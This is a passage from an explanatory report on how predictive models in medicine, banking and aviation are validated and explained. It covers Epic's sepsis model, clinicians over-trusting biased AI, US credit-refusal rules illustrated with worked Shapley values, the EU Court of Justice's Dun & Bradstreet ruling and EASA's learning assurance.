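Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the discrepancy in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, and hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also treated the clinician's response, such as an order for antibiotics, as the start of sepsis. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

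The model also used antibiotics as an input (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). A patient's score could rise because a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and the alert would then give the doctor no new information. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study of 77,000 patients that raised the same concern that the score might partly reflect doctors' existing suspicions. As with asthma in the pneumonia data, the model had learned from what hospitals did as well as from how ill the patients were.

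If administrators could see the inputs, as Epic says, a careful reader could have noticed that they included antibiotics and asked whether the score would work before treatment began. The Michigan researchers exposed the weakness by testing the score against outcomes. Access to the formula was not enough unless someone had the job of questioning it. Singh had such a job at Michigan, where he chaired a committee overseeing machine learning.

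### Epic's reply and the evidence of benefit

Epic replied that the Michigan researchers had not tuned the model to their hospital, and that their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to check many patients. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed more cases, and the choice of threshold can't explain the poor AUC, which measures performance across all thresholds. The lack of tuning is a better defence. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the score's accuracy varied between them and was worse where sepsis was more common.

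Epic also pointed to hospitals that had reported fewer deaths. At Prisma Health in South Carolina, the reported reduction was 4% in one account and 22% in another. These figures would be consistent if the first is in percentage points and the second is relative to the earlier death rate. Neither shows by itself that the score caused the improvement, because hospitals often change how they treat sepsis when they introduce an alert.

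The best evidence in Epic's favour is a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. Emergency patients whose clinicians could see the warnings received antibiotics sooner than those given usual care, and spent more days alive and out of hospital. A score that ranks patients poorly overall can still help if it makes a busy emergency department act sooner. The trial measured what patients and hospitals care about most, but it covered only one health system, and the result may not apply to wards, where sepsis is harder to predict.

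### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results appeared, and released it in 2022. *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company also switched to Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and organ damage. Hospitals can now adjust the model using data from their own past patients. The new version combines many decision trees and uses 66 features, so it is harder to understand than the old formula.

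The new version is also more accurate. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems that had switched to it, while the old version kept running in the background. Dutta and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing the scores to clinicians. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, did the same at Tufts Medicine in Boston with a copy not adjusted to local patients.

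| Where | Version | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan Medicine, 2021 | First | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | First | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems | Second, adjusted locally | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | Second, trained locally | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
| Tufts Medicine | Second, not adjusted | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

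Wong and colleagues found that the second version of Epic's sepsis model did better than the first at all four health systems they studied. It still did well when they counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. The extra complexity may not have caused the improvement, because Epic also changed the definition of sepsis and let hospitals adjust the model, and either change might have improved a simple formula too.

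These figures are less impressive from the perspective of staff who receive the alerts. The AUCs in the table measure performance over each patient's whole stay, usually using the highest score. Tuttle and colleagues argue that this overstates the model's performance. In their own per-patient analysis, they used only scores from the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it, so earlier false alarms did not count. Patients without sepsis also tended to have short stays, which left less time for a false alarm.

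When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked each prediction against the following eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Locally adjusted copies did better on similar tests, including one at Mass General Brigham, where the AUC over eight hours was 0.84. But the methods differed, so local adjustment may not explain the whole gap.

Hospitals often mute repeat alerts for several hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the burden on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than guessing. They suspect that an early false alert often silences a later correct one. A hospital that wants to mute alerts should test the score with muting on, because the published accuracy may not apply.

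The definition of sepsis also affects how well an alert appears to perform. At Mass General Brigham, 5,832 encounters counted as sepsis under Sepsis-3, but 2,366 did under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure. The AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.94 under the Medicare-based definition. A hospital and a vendor could both report honest results and still disagree about whether the alert works, so they should agree on a definition before testing it.

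None of the three studies measured whether the second version saves lives. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations still had the first. Independent testing has also been slow. TechTarget describes a review by Northwell Health researchers that found 22 outside evaluations of Epic's prediction tools, covering 34 sites.

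### Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

Clinicians who could see the basis for alerts might dismiss false ones more quickly. The best-known test of this idea in hospital medicine is a randomised experiment reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023). Its participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of them saw AI predictions with explanations and 231 saw predictions without them.

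Each participant read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Two cases had no AI predictions, to establish each person's normal accuracy. Six had AI predictions, some from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one.

Accuracy rose 4.4 percentage points above the baseline with the standard model and explanations, but fell 11.3 points below it with the biased model and no explanations. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that accuracy still fell by about nine points when the biased predictions came with explanations. The researchers concluded that explanations had not mitigated the harm.

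This is striking because the explanations exposed the problem. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians know that low bone density isn't a sign of pneumonia, but most of the drop in accuracy remained. They may not have understood the highlighting, or may have assumed that the system had found something they couldn't see.

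The experiment is an imperfect test of the FDA's rule. Software that analyses chest X-rays is already a device under the first criterion, and highlighted areas are much vaguer than a list of guideline criteria. The participants were also reading descriptions rather than treating patients. Still, the result supports the FDA's concern about automation bias better than the source the FDA cites, because it shows clinicians following bad medical advice even when they had grounds to doubt it in front of them.

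Later research suggests that the reader's expertise matters. In an experiment published in Nature Medicine in August 2026, primary care physicians and laypeople diagnosed skin conditions from images. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction, while others also received explanations, including text written by a language model (Digital Health Insights, 2026). AI assistance generally improved accuracy for both physicians and laypeople. But laypeople tended to accept wrong advice, while physicians were more likely to notice the mistakes, according to Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*. The effect of explanations also depended on how much the reader already knew.

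This fits the FDA's choice to limit the exemption to software for health professionals, but it doesn't show that professionals are safe from persuasive explanations. Vanderbilt University's *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted decision making in medicine* (2026) describes a review of 45 studies, which found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust but can also make them overtrust incorrect recommendations. Developers may not discover this in time, because they rarely test explanations on the people who will use them, according to *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment in which 85 healthcare practitioners read chest X-rays.

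There is also evidence in favour of explanations. *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* reports an experiment in which 125 people looked for bleeding in brain scans. They worked without AI, with its predictions alone, and with predictions plus annotations on the scan. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice did, and the annotations made them less likely to reject correct advice.

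These findings are compatible if explanations mainly make advice more persuasive, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose a system is right in 80 of 100 cases, and explanations lead clinicians to accept ten recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, eight of them correct and two wrong. If the clinicians' own judgement would have been wrong in those eight cases and right in the other two, they gain six correct diagnoses, even though they catch fewer of the system's errors. For a group of patients on whom the system is usually wrong, the same explanations would lower accuracy.

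A hospital might reasonably accept this trade for a system that is usually right. But the fourth criterion exempts software because clinicians can check its basis and do not rely primarily on it. If seeing the basis makes clinicians rely on the software more, the explanation weakens the safeguard that justified the exemption.

Clinicians may get more help from knowing where a system fails. If a doctor knew from a note that a model overdiagnoses pneumonia in patients over 80, they would know when to be suspicious without having to interpret highlighted pixels. The FDA already recommends that developers describe groups of patients for whom performance is poor or untested. But writing such a note requires checking the model's outputs against actual outcomes, and hurricane forecasting shows how far such checks can replace explanation.

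### Explanations as evidence in NHS safety cases

A British proposal would give explanations to people who have more time to examine them. England's National Health Service (NHS) has two safety standards for health software, DCB0129 and DCB0160. They require a hazard log, which records possible dangers and the measures against them, and a clinical safety case, which sets out the argument that the remaining risks are acceptable. The standards were written when most software followed fixed rules, and they do not specify what evidence about an AI model's reasoning these documents should include.

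Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, proposes to fill the gap without creating new paperwork. Developers and clinical safety officers would use explanation methods at five stages:

- to identify hazards, by examining which inputs the model depends on overall;
- to validate the model, by checking explanations of individual predictions against clinical expectations;
- to test whether clinicians can understand and use the explanations;
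- to show in the safety case how the identified risks have been controlled;
- to monitor the model in use, by watching for changes in the inputs it relies on.

Gigiu illustrates this with a simulated sepsis alert. A SHAP analysis shows that the model gives too much weight to age and white blood cell count, and too little to breathing rate and lactate, which often builds up in the blood of septic patients. The safety officer records a hazard because the model might miss unusual cases. The developers add data and retrain the model. SHAP then shows a better balance, and LIME suggests that individual predictions make clinical sense. Later audits check whether the balance changes.

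This seems a better use of explanations than showing them to a nurse during an emergency. A safety officer can spend days on a strange result, consult specialists and delay the software's introduction. The proposal is also cautious about how faithful explanations are, and treats them as "corroborative rather than conclusive" alongside tests of performance and bias. So far it is only a design by one independent researcher, and no trial has shown that safety officers would find more hazards this way.

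The sepsis example also shows how a sensible explanation could mislead a safety officer. Doctors often order a lactate test because they already suspect sepsis, and Wong and colleagues count the order as a sign that a clinician has recognised sepsis. A model that gives more weight to lactate may therefore look medically sound while copying doctors' suspicions. Epic's first version seems to have done this with antibiotics.

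At Mass General Brigham, the second version's AUC for Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions from before the first lactate order. A measure of its precision rose, so the fall may partly reflect which patients remained in the analysis. SHAP would give lactate a high weight whether the model was detecting illness or reflecting a doctor's suspicion. A safety officer would need a test like the one at Michigan, using only scores from before anyone had acted, to tell which it was.

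## Bank models and the duty to give reasons for refusing credit

Large American banks already employ people to examine models before anyone relies on them, as Gigiu wants NHS safety officers to do. Banks use models to detect fraud, estimate losses and decide who gets a loan, and they must answer for them to both supervisors and customers. Supervisors want to know whether a model is sound, which a bank can show with evidence from thousands of loans, but a customer who is refused a loan wants to know the reason for that particular decision.

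### How banks check their models

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on models, known to bankers as SR 11-7. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Both deal with model risk, the danger that a model causes a bank to lose money or make bad decisions. The agencies point out that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank uses it for the wrong purpose.

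Both versions rely on effective challenge, the critical review defined in the first section. In 2011 the agencies said it depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Incentives matter because a reviewer who delays a profitable model will be unpopular with the people who want to use it. The 2011 guidance therefore suggested linking reviewers' pay to the quality of their reviews. Under the new version, reviewers should have expertise, independence and standing, but banks decide how to secure them.

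In the first of validation's three parts, reviewers assess a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data. With a traditional scorecard, they can ask why each factor earns the points it does. A model made of thousands of decision trees has no comparable theory to examine. According to the 2026 guidance, interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models may be more practical in such cases.

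Benchmarking can show that a model is unusually inaccurate, but it is a poor way to find a flaw that several models share. Comparing the eight pneumonia models could not expose the asthma problem because all of them were trained on data from the same hospital patients.

The second part is outcomes analysis, the agencies' term for outcome verification. This is particularly hard for lenders because they learn whether approved borrowers repay, but not whether the people they refused would have repaid. A model could wrongly reject a whole group of reliable borrowers without producing any bad loans. A bank can reduce this problem by approving a small random sample of applicants who fall below its pass mark. Unlike a similar experiment on pneumonia patients, this mostly risks the bank's own money.

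The third part is ongoing monitoring, which checks whether a model still works as products, customers and markets change. If it doesn't, the bank may adjust the model's outputs, recalibrate the model or build a new one.

### What changed in 2026

Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) compares the two versions in detail. These are the main differences:

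| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | A broad range of quantitative methods | Only complex methods; not simple arithmetic or most fixed rules |
| Banks mainly concerned | No size limit at first; the FDIC later set $1 billion in assets for its banks | Over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Reviewers' independence | Detailed advice, including on pay | Enough to stay objective |
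| Vendor models | Obtain evidence from the developer and plan for disruption | Understand the model and monitor its results |
| Generative and agentic AI | Not mentioned | Excluded |

The agencies also state that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. In *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), the FDIC says more cautiously that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. Supervisors can still act if poor management of models breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. But an examiner who finds that nobody has tested a lending model now has to argue that the omission is unsafe rather than simply cite the guidance.

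The agencies had good reasons to loosen the old rules. Orrick reports that examiners and banks had applied them more rigidly than the agencies intended, especially at small banks. Reviewing a trivial spreadsheet every year takes time that reviewers could spend on a mortgage model. Under the new guidance, banks should focus on models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes, such as managing financial risk.

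Reviewers probably lose some of their influence inside the bank as a result. A reviewer who wanted to stop a model could once warn colleagues that supervisors expected an independent validation every year. That warning is less persuasive now, and effective challenge only works if the reviewer can get a model changed.

Excluding generative and agentic AI, meaning systems that produce content or take actions on their own, is harder to defend. The agencies' reason is that these systems are "novel and rapidly evolving", but that is also a reason for banks to want advice about them. Banks must still manage the risks under their general policies. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information about banks' use of AI "in the near future". On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA,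 still described the request as planned, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it since.

Meanwhile, examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* that the umbrella group for state regulators published questions and risk tiers for examiners in September. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. A week later, state attorneys general urged Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal agencies, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, cite six people who said in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain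 AI risks.

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners dated 4 November, is the most substantial step so far. Its title uses the government's term for AI, which a recent executive order adopted. The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses, and the OCC says it applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because SR 26-2 already deals with the rest. Examiners may rate a system by the harm it could do, the authority it has and the degree of human oversight, rather than by how advanced it is. For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

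The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the OCC's framework lists explainability among the factors a bank may consider. The OCC also warns that opacity can make an outcome harder to explain. However, the framework creates no new expectations for banks and doesn't change their existing legal duties, including the duty to tell people why they were refused a loan.

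### What American lenders must tell applicants

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days. The notice must give specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. A lender cannot just cite its internal policy or say that the applicant's score was too low. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the rule, which describes such statements as "insufficient".

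In its official interpretation of the rule, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice may say "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

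In 2022 the CFPB issued a circular telling lenders that the duty to give reasons for refusing credit applied even if they used complex algorithms. A second circular, in 2023, warned them not to pick reasons from the government's sample form that were not their real reasons. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents.

Despite the withdrawal, the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation remain in force, and none of them exempts a lender whose model is too complicated to explain. A lender must be able to identify the factors its model scored in order to describe them accurately. *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), from the consumer law centre NCLC, points out that the CFPB did not dispute what the withdrawn documents said. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67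 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final.

In April 2026 the CFPB weakened a different safeguard by removing from Regulation B all references to disparate impact, which occurs when a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) says the rule takes effect on 21 July and that courts may not agree with the CFPB's interpretation. Reasons sent to individual applicants are a poor substitute for a disparate impact test, because a pattern of unequal refusals only shows up when someone compares many decisions and each applicant sees only one notice.

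### Working out the reasons for one refusal

Choosing the main reasons is straightforward if a score simply adds up points, because the lender can see where the applicant lost them. It is harder when factors interact. An invented score shows the problem:

Score = 700 + 5H − C − 10M − (C × M)/2

H is the length of the applicant's credit history in years, C is the percentage of their card limits they are using, and M is the number of payments they have missed recently. The last term, the interaction, makes missed payments count for more when card use is high. An applicant with 2 years of history, 80% card use and 2 missed payments scores 700 + 10 − 80 − 20 − 80 = 530, which is below the pass mark of 680, so the lender refuses the loan.

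The lender can use Shapley values to divide the shortfall among the three factors. The economist Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to share a group's winnings among its members, and the explanation method SHAP uses them to share out a prediction. For factor i out of n factors, the value is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S is a set of factors that doesn't include i, and the sum covers every such set. v(S) is the score when the factors in S have the applicant's values and the others have the values of a reference person, or baseline. The fraction weights the sets so that the formula gives the same result as replacing the baseline's values with the applicant's one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in the score when factor i is replaced.

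Suppose the baseline is the average of all applicants, with 18 years of history, 40% card use and 1 missed payment. That profile scores 720. Changing the history to 2 years lowers the score to 640, then changing card use to 80% lowers it to 580, and changing missed payments to 2 lowers it to 530. The table shows these steps in its first row and the other five orders below it:

| Order of changes | History | Card use | Missed payments |
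|---|---|---|---|
| History, card use, missed payments | −80 | −60 | −50 |
| History, missed payments, card use | −80 | −80 | −30 |
| Card use, history, missed payments | −80 | −60 | −50 |
| Card use, missed payments, history | −80 | −60 | −50 |
| Missed payments, history, card use | −80 | −80 | −30 |
| Missed payments, card use, history | −80 | −80 | −30 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **−80** | **−70** | **−40** |

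Short history always lowers the score by 80 points because its effect doesn't depend on the other two factors. Higher card use lowers it by 60 points if there is one missed payment and by 80 if there are already two, so its average effect is 70. The three values add up to −190, the difference between 720 and 530. The lender would rank short history first, card use second and missed payments third.

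The lender could also compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose they typically have 6 years of history, 40% card use and no missed payments, which gives a score of 690. History now costs only 20 points. Card use costs 40 points if it changes before missed payments and 80 if it changes after them. Missed payments cost 60 points if they change first and 100 if they change second. The averages are:

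| Factor | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| History | −80 | −20 |
| Card use | −70 | −60 |
| Missed payments | −40 | −80 |
| Total | −190 | −160 |

The ranking has reversed, although the applicant, the model and the decision are the same. Regulation B's official interpretation accepts both comparisons for credit scoring systems, along with other methods that give substantially similar results. Two lenders could therefore use this score to refuse the same person, give different main reasons, and both comply.

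A lender with three factors could avoid the problem by listing them all, but a real model may have hundreds, and the ranking then determines which four the applicant hears about. Suppose this lender listed only two reasons, and the missed payments were a credit bureau's mistake. The comparison with all applicants would produce a notice about history and card use, so the applicant might never find the mistake.

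The ranking is also a poor guide to what the applicant should do. History comes first in one list, but the applicant would need a 32-year history to pass if nothing else changed. Missed payments come first in the other, but even a clean record would raise the score only to 630. Card use comes first in neither list, although cutting it to 5% would bring the score to exactly 680, even with the two missed payments.

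Shapley values show which inputs moved an applicant's score away from a stated baseline, and by how much, so the applicant can dispute an input that is wrong. But if the model contained a flaw like the asthma rule, the values would measure its effect quite accurately without showing that it was a mistake.

### Why explanation methods disagree

The two rankings disagree even though the formula is short and completely public. An interpretable model like those in the pneumonia section would not solve this. Without the interaction term, history would still come first in the comparison with all applicants, and card use in the comparison with people who just passed. The lender has to decide what to compare the applicant with, because the model does not determine it.

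Another method, gradient times input, multiplies each of the applicant's values by how steeply the score changes with that value at that point. One more percentage point of card use would lower this applicant's score by 2 points, and one more missed payment would lower it by 50. Multiplying these effects by the applicant's 80% card use and 2 missed payments gives −160 and −100, while history contributes +10. Card use is now the main reason, so each of the three factors has come first under some recognised method.

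In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, on data that included German credit records. The methods often differed on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, and even whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. Most of the data scientists the team interviewed had run into such disagreements at work. They had no agreed way to resolve them and often just used a method they preferred.

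Some disagreement also comes from approximation. An exact calculation needs a score for every combination of factors: 8 scores for 3 factors, but more than a billion for 30. Software therefore usually samples the combinations or uses the structure of a particular type of model to shorten the calculation. Some combinations may describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 18 years of credit history. The model was not trained on anyone like that, so its score for them may mean very little.

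This freedom lets a lender pick convenient reasons, which is the danger that *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* describes. A lender that doesn't want to defend a controversial factor could look for a baseline that ranks it lower. Regulators could limit this by requiring lenders to choose a method and baseline in advance, record them and use them for every applicant. Other rankings could still be correct, but the rule would stop lenders from choosing among them case by case.

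### The European right to an explanation

European law requires a different kind of explanation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this right on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22).

The case began when a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract. It had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which sells business and credit information. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and an Austrian court found that it had not explained enough. The city authority in Vienna then declined to enforce that finding, and the customer's challenge led another court to refer questions to the Court of Justice.

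The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

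A lender could tell the applicant in the example that it scores credit history, card use and missed payments, that missed payments count for more when card use is high, and that the applicant would have passed with 5% card use. This explanation is more useful than either ranking because it mentions the interaction and gives the applicant something to do. It also doesn't depend on a baseline. The lender still has to choose which change to mention, since many other combinations of changes would reach 680.

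Because the Court's test includes the word "actually", a post-hoc approximation that gives plausible reasons but misdescribes the model would not satisfy it. It remains unclear how an ordinary customer could discover that the reasons were inaccurate.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake, as an Austrian provision generally did. This procedure resembles Cofone and Strandburg's proposal to give regulators details that competitors would not see.

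This is a sensible way to handle secrecy, but it does not help a judge when the model is too complex to follow. The right also covers only automated decisions, so a lender may avoid it if a person really makes the decision. In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21), the Court closed one large gap by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The duty in the Austrian case could therefore fall on Dun & Bradstreet and not only on the phone company.

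### When the lender does not hold the evidence

American law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, even when they bought the score from another company. The 2026 guidance acknowledges that vendors may withhold the code, data and methods behind their models. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still want banks to understand a vendor's model and check its results, but they no longer detail the evidence banks should get from the vendor. Large banks can insist on access in their contracts, but a small bank may have to accept the product without it.

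Suppose the lender in the example had bought its score from a vendor and received only the number 530. It could monitor how well the score predicts repayment, which would help it answer its supervisor. But it couldn't calculate Shapley values without the formula or permission to run other profiles through the vendor's system. Vendors often supply reason codes with their scores to fill this gap. The lender would then pass on the vendor's reasons under its own name, without knowing which baseline the vendor had used or whether the codes described the model accurately.

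The same split exists in Europe. Piernot, in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, argues that EU law is getting better at identifying who must explain a decision, but that the organisation responsible often lacks the evidence to do so. The data, the model and the business rules may belong to different companies. Firms often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, settings, thresholds or later processing that shaped the result. Vendors also update their models, so a lender investigating a complaint may be testing a different model from the one that refused the customer.

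Even a small update would matter in the example. If the vendor raised the deduction for each missed payment from 10 points to 20, the applicant would score 510 instead of 530, and 5% card use would no longer be enough to pass. A lender that reran the application on the new version would give the applicant the wrong advice.

On 11 September 2026, four US federal agencies asked for comment on proposed guidance about how banks should manage suppliers (*Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). In November they extended the comment period (Federal Reserve, *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance*, 2026). Lenders can ask for better contracts without waiting for the outcome. To explain a refusal months later, a lender needs the applicant's inputs, the exact model version, the pass mark, the method for choosing reasons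 and the right to run that version again.

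## Aircraft systems and the evidence certifiers ask for

Makers of aircraft software routinely record which version is which. Before the software can be used in flight, they must also show a certifier why each part of it exists. Nobody can show this for a trained neural network, because no engineer decided what its parts should do. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) are now working out what other evidence they will accept.

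### From requirement to code to test

Both agencies accept the same software standard, called DO-178C in the US and ED-12C in Europe. Suppose engineers following it are building a warning for low cabin pressure. They write a requirement that the warning must sound within two seconds of the pressure crossing a set limit, then divide it into smaller requirements for reading the sensor, comparing the values and sounding the horn. They write code for each smaller requirement and test the code against it. A certifier can then trace any requirement to its code and tests, and any piece of code back to the requirement that justifies it.

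For more critical software, engineers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. Code that no test ran suggests a missing test or a function that nobody asked for. The amount of work depends on the software's design assurance level, which reflects how severe the effects of a failure could be, from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous), C (major) and D (minor) to E (no effect on safety).

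None of this gives a pilot the reason for a particular warning. But after a false warning, an investigator can follow the records back to a line of code, the requirement behind it and the people who approved it.

According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, these links "are broken" when a system learns its task. Engineers can still write requirements for a network as a whole, but below that level they have only thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Coverage testing also stops working. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can produce 100% coverage. If a network had learned something like the asthma rule, no untested line of code would reveal it.

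### Learning assurance

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, EASA proposes to examine how the network learned, an approach it calls learning assurance. Developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, that the network performs as required, and that it will keep doing so on new data and under disturbance.

One of EASA's use cases is a camera-based landing aid. Developers of such a system would first specify the data they need, then check that the images are correctly labelled and represent the conditions of real flights. They would train the network, test it on separate images, and document every step, so that an auditor could trace the finished network back to its data and training run. Training takes place on powerful computers on the ground, so the developers must also show that the network behaves the same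 way on the smaller computer in the aircraft.

EASA also asks for a measurable limit on how much worse the network could do on images it has never seen. The simplest such limit comes from basic statistics. If the true error rate is p, the chance of passing n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n. A network that makes no errors on 30,000 images therefore has an error rate below about 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence.

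The 30,000 images must be independent. Video frames from 100 landings would count as far fewer than 30,000 separate tests, because consecutive frames look almost the same. The images must also come from the conditions the aircraft will meet. Robustness tests add noise, glare and other disturbances to check whether small changes in an image cause large changes in the output.

Developers have to declare an operational design domain, the range of conditions a neural network is built for. For a landing aid, it might cover daylight, certain kinds of runway and a minimum visibility. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about EASA's latest proposals, reports that EASA treats the declared domain as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers can't link an output to a rule, but they can check whether the network produced it under conditions they had tested.

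The weakness of a domain is that it lists only the conditions somebody thought of. The water utility's network in the first section could have passed all its tests within a carefully declared range of pressures and flows, because nobody would have thought to list the extra sensors as a condition. EASA has given developers no further guidance on defining these domains, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a paper from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a tabular language for describing them.

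Monitoring in service is meant to catch some of what the domain leaves out. EASA wants operators to record data so that they can check that the system stays safe and investigate accidents. The network doesn't change in flight. Developers can retrain it on the ground, but they must then put the new version through a controlled change process.

EASA accepts that developers may never be able to open the black box completely, and asks them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. To limit what can go wrong, it will at first exclude networks trained on labelled data from systems at the two highest assurance levels, which for aircraft are levels A and B.

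### Explanations for developers, investigators and crew

EASA defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. The definition includes timing because some people need explanations much more quickly than others.

Developers need to find errors and undesirable biases in the model, and certifiers need to know its limits. After something goes wrong, maintenance staff and investigators need to work out what the model did. All of them have time to study technical detail, so EASA groups their needs together. Pilots and air traffic controllers instead need to anticipate what the system will do and understand its output soon enough to use it, and a description of the network's weights would hinder them.

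EASA avoids much of the trouble with the American rule on hospital software by putting most of the checking before and after the flight. The American rule relies on the clinician at the bedside to check the basis of a recommendation. EASA's approach still depends on faithful explanations. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that explanation methods can support certification by allowing people to audit automated systems. They also warn that explainability can be "illusory" and that engineers must validate the explanations. A heat map highlighting the runway would reassure a certifier, but it could be as uninformative as Rudin's husky and flute images.

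### Levels of AI and who stays accountable

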